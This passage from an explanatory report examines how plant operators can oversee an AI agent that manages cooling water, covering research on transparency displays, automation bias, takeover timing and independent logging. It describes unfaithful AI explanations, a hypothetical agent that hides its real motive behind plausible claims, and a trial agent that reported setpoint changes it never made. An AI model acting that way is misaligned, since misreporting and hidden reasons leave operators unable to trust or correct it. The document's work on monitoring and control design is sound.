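| Bad transfers accepted | 10 | 10 |

The display raises accuracy from 75% to 84%, which is useful because reactor A gets more cooling water when B can spare it. But the same ten bad transfers go ahead. The pattern was less extreme in two earlier vehicle experiments that the 2024 paper summarizes, where the gains came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice. The fuller display also made people more inclined to agree with the program in general. In another experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people rejected less of the bad advice when transparency increased and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

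The automation's reliability also affects whether transparency helps. Before each set of decisions, Gegoff and colleagues, whose work the same paper describes, told participants how reliable the automation would be. When reliability was low, transparency helped people reject wrong advice and made them less likely to dismiss correct advice. When reliability was high, people accepted more wrong advice, and transparency didn't fix that. Gegoff and colleagues suggest participants may not have looked closely at the explanations.

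This finding is the most worrying one for a plant. An owner would be unlikely to keep an agent that was wrong a quarter of the time. If a good agent makes one bad transfer in 200, the operator will have seen a long run of sound explanations before the false one about B's sensor.

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), participants given more transparency also verified the automation less often, but their decisions were no more accurate and their workload didn't change. The paper counts less frequent checking as a benefit, along with faster decisions. That is fair if the display already contains what a check would find. At reactor B it might not, because the agent could cite the sensor's old fault without mentioning that the sensor was replaced.

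High-risk missions had the opposite effect. Participants checked the automation more and rejected more of its wrong advice, but their workload also increased. This supports showing the consequences of a mistake on the screen, such as an alarm in 12 minutes if the sensor is right. Warnings on every small adjustment would probably soon lose their effect.

Displaying the agent's confidence can lead operators to reject good advice along with bad. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, about half the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When confidence was lower, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and took longer, with no net benefit. In an earlier study of icing decisions, pilots who saw the automation's changing confidence were less prone to follow wrong advice, but many disagreed with all low-confidence advice, including the correct advice.

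More recent work supports transparency but is less helpful for choosing a design. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, and that letting them choose the level was no better than fixing it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), some participants in a simplified ship-collision task received instructions before the task explaining which factors the aid used. They followed its advice more and performed better. This suggests that plant operators should learn some of what they need to know about an agent in training, where it takes up no screen space.

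### From a good decision to a well-run plant

A participant in the vehicle task is finished after picking the right vehicle, but an operator who decides that the agent is wrong still has to restore the cooling water, check the sensor and stop the agent from repeating the transfer.

The timing is different as well, because B can warm by another 2 °C after its water is restored.

| When the operator restores the water | B's temperature then | Highest temperature | Result |
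|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 5 | 86.5 °C | 88.5 °C | No alarm |
| Minute 11 | 89.5 °C | 91.5 °C | Alarm, no shutdown |
| Minute 19 | 93.5 °C | 95 °C | Alarm and shutdown |

Whether the operator questions the agent at all during the first 18 minutes matters much more here than saving a few seconds on the decision, which makes almost no difference. A plant experiment should therefore record temperatures, shutdowns and lost production as well as correct decisions.

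*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a paper by the Army model's developers, reports that task performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. Its tasks involved a robotic squad member and the management of military vehicles. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe found the results of such studies less consistent, and noted that the evidence would be stronger with a comparison group that had no transparency display. The 2009 Halden study, which is closer to a process plant, did not find the expected benefit.

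Hidden automation is still not a safe default. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe also examined the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which hidden software acted on faulty sensor readings. Boeing had considered a light to warn pilots if the software failed, but later combined it with another system's failure indicator. The company presumed the software was fail-safe and could run in the background.

They still don't recommend displaying everything. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently, and drivers would gain little from being told about each correction. In the two-reactor plant, the flow controllers can stay in the background most of the time, but the interface should show the agent's belief about B's sensor because an operator may know something that contradicts it.

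### Is the stated reason the real one?

These experiments largely assumed that the display described the automation correctly. The vehicle program's explanation showed the conditions and weights behind its recommendation. A language model's explanation is generated text, which can be convincing without describing what led to the action.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what influenced the model. One test is to add a hint toward a particular answer to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning is not faithful. In experiments at Anthropic in 2025, models trained to write out their reasoning before answering usually didn't mention the hints that changed their answers.

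Something similar could happen at the two-reactor plant. Suppose the agent's standing instruction mentions that A is behind on production, which prompts it to look for spare cooling water. It finds the old maintenance note and justifies the transfer entirely by B's sensor. A technician then confirms that the sensor is accurate. The agent proposes the same transfer again, this time claiming that B's feed is weaker than expected. Both explanations sound reasonable, but neither mentions A's production shortfall, so the operator has been correcting reasons that didn't prompt the proposal.

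An explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful, meaning it doesn't give the agent's real reason. If an agent justifies a transfer by saying "B's sensor reads 4 °C high," the operator can test that claim with another thermometer. If the claim is false, the transfer has lost its justification, whether or not the claim was the agent's real reason. Faithfulness matters more for predicting what the agent will do next, because an operator who has the wrong reason will expect the wrong behavior.

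A faithful explanation can also be incomplete. In a 2024 talk at the Norwegian institute IFE, which hosts the Halden experiments, Skraaning listed ways automation can fail as a system. For example, it may not detect its own limitations, or it may pursue its goals without detecting that part of the process has failed. An agent that has never received the record of the sensor's replacement cannot mention it, however accurately it reports its reasoning.

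Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe describe two ways to make an AI system understandable. Developers can build a model that people can interpret directly, or use a more complex model and explain its output afterward in simplified form. The second approach gives operators a rationale, but they have to trust that the simplification kept the important parts.

A plant can use some of the first approach even with a language model. Engineers could require the agent to submit its estimate of B's temperature to a fixed program, which then calculates how much water B can spare. If that program is the invented plant's optimizer, the agent's estimate of 80 °C gives 27 m³/h, and the sensor's reading of 84 °C gives 15 m³/h. The display can then attribute 12 m³/h of the transfer to the agent's estimate without relying on the agent's own explanation. The agent still arrives at 80 °C through open-ended reasoning,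 but the operator knows which number to challenge.

### Displays built from records

Ordinary software can supply much of the rest by logging every command that reaches a controller, reading the values back and recording which documents the agent opened. The agent does not write these records, so they remain accurate even if its own account is wrong. In the Korean trial, for example, the agent reported setpoint changes it had never made.

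| Operator's question | Agent's explanation | Independent record |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | "I moved 30 m³/h from B to A." | Setpoints of 130 and 70, written from the agent's account |
| Did it take effect? | "The flows are confirmed." | Flow meters at 130 and 70 |
| How hot is B? | "80 °C." | Sensor at 84 °C |
| What did the agent consult? | "The sensor's maintenance history." | It opened last spring's note but not this morning's calibration record |
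| What will happen? | "B will settle at 84 °C or lower." | Calculated from the sensor reading: 90 °C after 12 minutes |
| Why does it distrust the sensor? | "The sensor is known to read high." | No record |

The row on sources is particularly useful because the log shows that the agent never opened the calibration record, an omission the agent would be unlikely to mention in its explanation. The operator can open that record without judging the agent's whole argument.

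A log of sources shows only what the agent had access to. The agent might have opened the right document and ignored it, or given one sentence too much weight. Engineers can investigate this in a simulator by removing a document and running the agent again. Suppose the agent transfers water in 18 of 20 runs with an old note among its sources. If that falls to 4 of 20 without the note, the note affects the decision. If it falls only to 17, something else is driving the decision. These runs would take too long during an upset, but the company could do them before allowing the agent to write setpoints.

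Calculations need the same treatment as documents. The agent's heat calculation might rely on this relationship:

heat removed = *k* × (B's temperature − average cooling-water temperature)

Here *k* describes how easily heat passes through the cooling surfaces. Suppose the water averages 24 °C. At 80 °C, B would be 56 °C warmer than the water, and at 84 °C it would be 60 °C warmer. If scale has reduced *k* by about 7%, a reactor at 84 °C loses only as much heat as a clean one at 80 °C. An agent that assumed clean surfaces would therefore calculate 80 °C and take this as proof that the sensor was wrong.

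A display that showed only "Heat calculation supports 80 °C" would make the agent's case look stronger than it is. If the display also listed the calculation's inputs, including "cooling surfaces: clean", an experienced operator would have specific assumptions to challenge. Software can provide that list if the agent must use a fixed calculation tool that logs its inputs.

Records can mislead operators too. If B's sensor really read 4 °C high, the record-based display would show 84 °C and forecast an alarm that would come later than predicted or not at all. The agent's explanation would then be more useful, because it would point to a fault that the instrument reading couldn't reveal.

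So the operator needs to see both the agent's claim and the records, each clearly labeled, along with the documents and assumptions behind the claim. The display could also suggest a check that would settle the disagreement, such as reading a second thermometer. That would be more useful than a longer explanation and would give the operator a reason to look at the reactor before accepting the agent's claim.

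## Can operators notice a failing agent and take over in time?

A screen that shows reactor B's sensor reading of 84 °C next to the agent's figure of 80 °C helps only if the operator looks at it, recognizes which number is wrong and still has time to restore the cooling water. Psychologists have studied these steps for decades, mostly with automation much simpler than an AI agent.

### Why people stop checking

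In this research, complacency means monitoring automation less closely than the situation calls for. Automation bias means giving too much weight to what the automation reports or recommends. This bias leads to omission errors, when a person misses a problem because the automation gave no warning, and commission errors, when a person follows bad advice. In the two-reactor plant, an operator makes an omission error by ignoring B because the agent has reported nothing unusual, and a commission error by approving the transfer of 30 m³/h.

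*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, links both problems to attention. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one. The review found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Control room operators also have to handle phone calls, work permits and alarms from other units. Dealing with those and leaving a reliable agent alone is usually a good use of their time, so reminding them to stay vigilant probably won't change much.

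In 2008, Manzey and two colleagues published a process-control experiment that resembles the situation at reactor B. Twenty-four people ran a simulation of a spacecraft's cabin-air system, with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. The researchers recorded which readings participants opened to verify each diagnosis and found that, on the whole, they opened too few. Some participants followed the aid when its diagnosis was false, and they tended to be the ones who had checked least. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

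To fully check the claim that B's sensor reads 4 °C high, an operator might consult a second thermometer, the calibration record, the temperature of the water leaving the reactor and the date of the last cleaning. An operator who opens only the maintenance note that the agent cites is relying on a source the agent chose.

### Eleven minutes of work in ten minutes

Even a careful operator can run out of time. Suppose the operator of reactor B needs six minutes to diagnose the problem and one minute to enter the new setpoints, and the extra cooling then takes four minutes to stop the temperature rise, for a total of 11 minutes.

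| | Warned only by the alarm | Notices the agent's belief at once |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Minute 12 | Minute 0 |
| Diagnosis complete | Minute 18 | Minute 6 |
| Setpoints restored | Minute 19 | Minute 7 |
| Rise would stop | Minute 23 | Minute 11 |
| Result | Shutdown at minute 22 | Peak of 89.5 °C, no alarm |

An operator who waits for the alarm acts one minute too late. Showing the agent's belief at the moment of the transfer gives the operator 12 more minutes, but doesn't guarantee that the operator will use them.

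Diagnosis times also vary. Suppose they are spread evenly between two and ten minutes. After the alarm, only operators who finish within five minutes prevent the shutdown, which is (5 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 37.5% of them. An operator who notices the displayed belief within seven minutes of the transfer succeeds even with the slowest diagnosis. If a share *q* of operators notice it that early and the rest wait for the alarm, then

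share who prevent the shutdown = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.375

Nearly 88% succeed when *q* is 80%, but half do when it is 20%. The same display can therefore be very effective or nearly useless depending on *q*, and complacency is one of the things that lowers it.

Operators can save time by acting before they finish diagnosing. Returning both flows to 100 m³/h is reasonable whether the sensor is right or wrong, because a mistake would only reduce production from A. An operator with standing permission to do this could restore the water at minute 13, and B would peak at 92.5 °C. This works because the transfer is easy to reverse. If the agent had since raised A's feed, A might need its extra water, and the operator would have to cut the feed as well.

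### The evidence that higher automation means harder falls

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis Onnasch led in 2014, which covered 18 experiments.

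The degree of automation (DOA) depends on how many stages of a job the automation performs and how fully it performs each one. At reactor B, the stages are collecting the readings, concluding that B is at 80 °C, choosing the transfer and writing the setpoints. An agent that does all four has a higher DOA than one that does only the first two.

The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. A tau of +1 means the rankings have the same order, and −1 means they have the opposite order. Ties make tau less extreme. With three conditions, there are three pairs to compare. If the highest degree of automation gives the best performance and the other two tie, two pairs agree and one is a tie, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

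| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation stopped working | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages support the idea, but the individual results differ a lot. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, two found that it improved with more automation and four found no effect.

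The trade-off looked much stronger in experiments where automation went beyond analyzing information and began to choose actions, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch's team concluded that people who might have to take over should keep some role in choosing actions. That advice is sensible for reactor B, but the −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, both from Manzey's group.

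The method also counted a difference only if it was statistically significant, so a small experiment that missed a real effect contributed a zero. Tau describes the order of the results, not their size, so an owner can't use it to estimate whether a higher degree of automation would delay a takeover by five seconds or five minutes.

### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

Most of the participants in those experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same pattern among licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. Eight crews carried out procedures using four versions of a computerized system, from manual to highly automated. In each scenario, a valve failed to close.

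The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it should fall. The researchers found no effect of the degree of automation on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections.

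- The valve failed, but the automated procedure system did not. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
- The awareness questionnaire asked how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
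- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections and kept their skeptical conclusion.

The study's eight crews are too few to reliably reveal rare mistakes. If a highly automated procedure caused one crew in ten to mishandle the valve, there would be a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that none of the eight did so. The small sample is a weaker objection to the awareness result, because the study did find an effect, but the questionnaire may have measured the wrong kind of awareness.

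The first objection matters most for an AI agent. In the two-reactor plant, the stuck valve would correspond to a cooling pump that failed while the agent was working properly. A good agent might well help the operator handle that failure, but the nuclear result gives little indication of what happens when the agent itself fails.

### The exchange with Kaber

Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned the wider theory in an exchange with David Kaber, an engineering professor who had run several of the experiments in the meta-analysis. Kaber acknowledged that studies of levels of automation gave inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he still considered the levels useful to designers and the best tool available, and he wanted more detailed models.

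Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that more detail would not fix a faulty concept. They noted that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. They put those four in a table with early results from a nuclear study of their own, which appears to be the one with the stuck valve.

| Participants | Tau for routine performance | Tau for situation awareness |
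|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their specialty | −0.82 | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel in futuristic scenarios | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | Not measured |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | +1 |

This is a weak basis for predicting what professionals will do, as Jamieson and Skraaning argue, but it is also a weak basis for concluding that the trade-off disappears among them. The first experiment had six participants, and the second had three in each condition. When their aid was unreliable, the air traffic controllers tended to do better without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14), so it counts as no effect.

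How the last row is classified depends on the definitions of routine performance and failure. The table lists the nuclear crews' result under routine performance, but the 2020 paper treats their handling of the valve as performance during a failure and, as Wickens and colleagues quote it, includes no routine measure.

Jamieson and Skraaning also cite several airlines that wrote policies around a fixed hierarchy of levels of automation, then dropped it because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. A plant would have the same difficulty. If the agent controlled the cooling water while an operator set the feed and an optimizer adjusted the product, no single level would describe the arrangement.

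Wickens (2017) defended the trade-off model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of it could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Both sides could be partly right, because a rough model can prompt a designer to ask what happens when automation fails even if it can't predict how a particular crew will perform.

### What a control room can take from the dispute

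Neither set of results covers the mistake at reactor B very well. The meta-analysis defined performance during a failure as how well people did the job by hand after the automation had broken down completely. The agent at reactor B keeps running, writing valid setpoints and giving reasons for them, so the operator first has to realize that they need to take over.

Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the definition of automation failure in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), using three aviation events to argue that researchers often define it too narrowly. The article drew 15 commentaries, and by the two researchers' account, none defended the stereotyped failures common in experiments. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that cockpit interfaces have to show what automation is doing even when it "performs as designed" and the result is still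 unsafe. The same problem can arise in a plant when a water transfer passes every check but is still unsafe.

An owner therefore can't rely on the nuclear study to show that experienced operators will cope, or on the meta-analysis to estimate how often operators will fail. Testing the owner's own crews in a simulator, with the agent they will supervise, would give better evidence. The exercises should include false diagnoses that the agent defends and sudden loss of the agent. The crews should also have their usual phone calls and other units to look after, because complacency appears when operators have several tasks competing for their attention.

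Simulator studies for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission address the narrower design choice of whether automation should act only after a person agrees (management by consent) or act unless a person objects (management by exception). In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared the two during emergency procedures at a simulated pressurized water reactor. Participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews.

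Management by exception produced faster responses on some tasks, but in some scenarios it also increased time pressure and workload, particularly when the tasks were simple. Participants' trust did not differ overall between the two arrangements, but their prior tendency to trust automation predicted how they used it. Watkins and colleagues conclude that the effects of more automation depend on the task and the person.

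These studies didn't test AI advisers, so they provide little evidence about whether operators would believe a persuasive but false explanation. But in the water transfer, if the operator is on the phone and doesn't respond, B keeps its water under consent and loses it under exception.

### Twenty approvals an hour

Requiring consent for everything creates a different problem, because reviewing proposals can take up much of the operator's time. As another illustration, suppose the agent makes 20 proposals an hour and the operator spends 90 seconds on each. Reviewing them takes 30 minutes of every hour. If one in 200 proposals is harmful, an eight-hour shift with 160 proposals contains 0.8 harmful ones on average, and 55% of shifts contain at least one.

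Now suppose the operator rejects three quarters of the harmful proposals and mistakenly rejects 5% of the good ones. In an average shift, the operator makes 0.6 correct rejections and about eight mistaken ones, so the agent is correct in about 93% of the cases where the operator objects. An operator who learned this from experience would reasonably start to object less often, and would then more easily approve the next false claim about B's sensor.

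Asking operators to approve fewer, more important proposals could help. Fixed rules could send a proposal to the operator only if it cuts a reactor's cooling by more than 10 m³/h in total, or if it relies on a temperature that differs from the sensor reading by more than 3 °C. The transfer at reactor B meets both conditions. The table compares this arrangement with two others, using invented detection rates.

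| Arrangement | Time per hour | Harmful proposals that get through per shift |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 get 90 seconds; operator catches 75% of harmful ones | 30 minutes | 0.20 |
| All 20 get 30 seconds; operator catches 25% | 10 minutes | 0.60 |
| Rules select two, including 90% of harmful ones; each gets five minutes; operator catches 75% | 10 minutes | 0.26 |

When the operator sees only selected proposals, about one in 22 is harmful, compared with one in 200 without selection, so a close check is more likely to find a harmful one. The operator also has five minutes for each decision, enough to open a calibration record or call a technician.

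The result depends heavily on the selection rules. If the rules picked out only half of the harmful proposals, 0.5 harmful proposals would get through per shift, little better than with a hurried review of every proposal. An owner should check a sample of the proposals that went through without approval, preferably away from the control desk.

### Practicing the takeover

Regular manual control is the oldest remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of every shift; 15 minutes is about 3% of an eight-hour shift. In early laboratory work, Wickens and a colleague found that people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring automation. An operator who divides the water between A and B by hand every day will know roughly how quickly B warms after losing 10 m³/h.

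Manual practice does less to teach operators when to doubt an agent. An operator who balances two flows well could still believe an agent's plausible but false claim about a sensor. Simulator exercises can teach this, although, as Bainbridge recognized, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. The exercises should therefore vary the agent's false claims. If every exercise involves a thermometer, operators will learn to check thermometers and may miss a false claim about the feed.

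In the experiment with the cabin-air system, people who had experienced failures in training checked more afterward, which gives some reason for optimism. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used this kind of training, so performance might fall less on average after a breakdown in a plant that did. How long the benefit lasts also matters, because operators have plenty of time to fall back into old habits if an agent makes no noticeable mistake for six months.

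### Handing over in stages

A staged handover would spare the operator from taking over everything at once. In the two-reactor plant, it might work like this:

1. The agent stops making new changes and lists the ones still in progress.
2. The operator enters an estimate of each reactor's temperature and sees it next to the sensor readings.
3. The operator takes control of both cooling flows together.
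4. The agent keeps its read-only access and can answer questions, but it cannot write setpoints until the operator restores its permission.

The operator and the agent can't split the third step, because A and B share a fixed supply. If the operator gave B another 20 m³/h while the agent still controlled A, the two would compete for the same water.

This procedure suits planned handovers, such as those before sensor maintenance, but it may be too slow during an upset. If each of the four steps took two minutes, the handover would take eight of the ten minutes between B's alarm and its shutdown. In an emergency, the first action should therefore be to restore the last known safe flows.

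The handover also needs a trigger. An agent can request help when it loses a data connection or its confidence is low, but it has no reason to when its confidence is high that B is at 80 °C. In that case, the trigger has to come from outside the agent, such as an alarm on the 4 °C difference between its figure and the sensor's.

### A fallback that does not wait for the operator

The operator in the first calculation was one minute late, and no training program can guarantee that an operator will act a minute sooner. A fixed rule that restores both flows when B's sensor reaches 92 °C would act at minute 16, in time to prevent the shutdown. An operator who finishes the diagnosis at minute 18 would then find the reactor hot but no longer heading for a shutdown, and could take another ten minutes to find out why.

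Bainbridge proposed that process plants shut down automatically when the automation fails, provided that stopping does not cause damage or instability. Restoring the water is a milder response that keeps both reactors running, but it needs the same kind of check. If the agent had already raised A's feed, the fallback would have to return the feed to its old value too.

To prevent a repeat of the transfer, the rule also needs to remove the agent's permission to write the two setpoints until a person restores it. Each use of the fallback should count against the agent. If the fallback were used on B every week, the plant would avoid shutdowns and the agent's record might look excellent, but operators would learn to expect someone or something else to deal with the problem. An owner could set a limit in advance, such as two uses in a month, after which every cut in cooling needs approval again.
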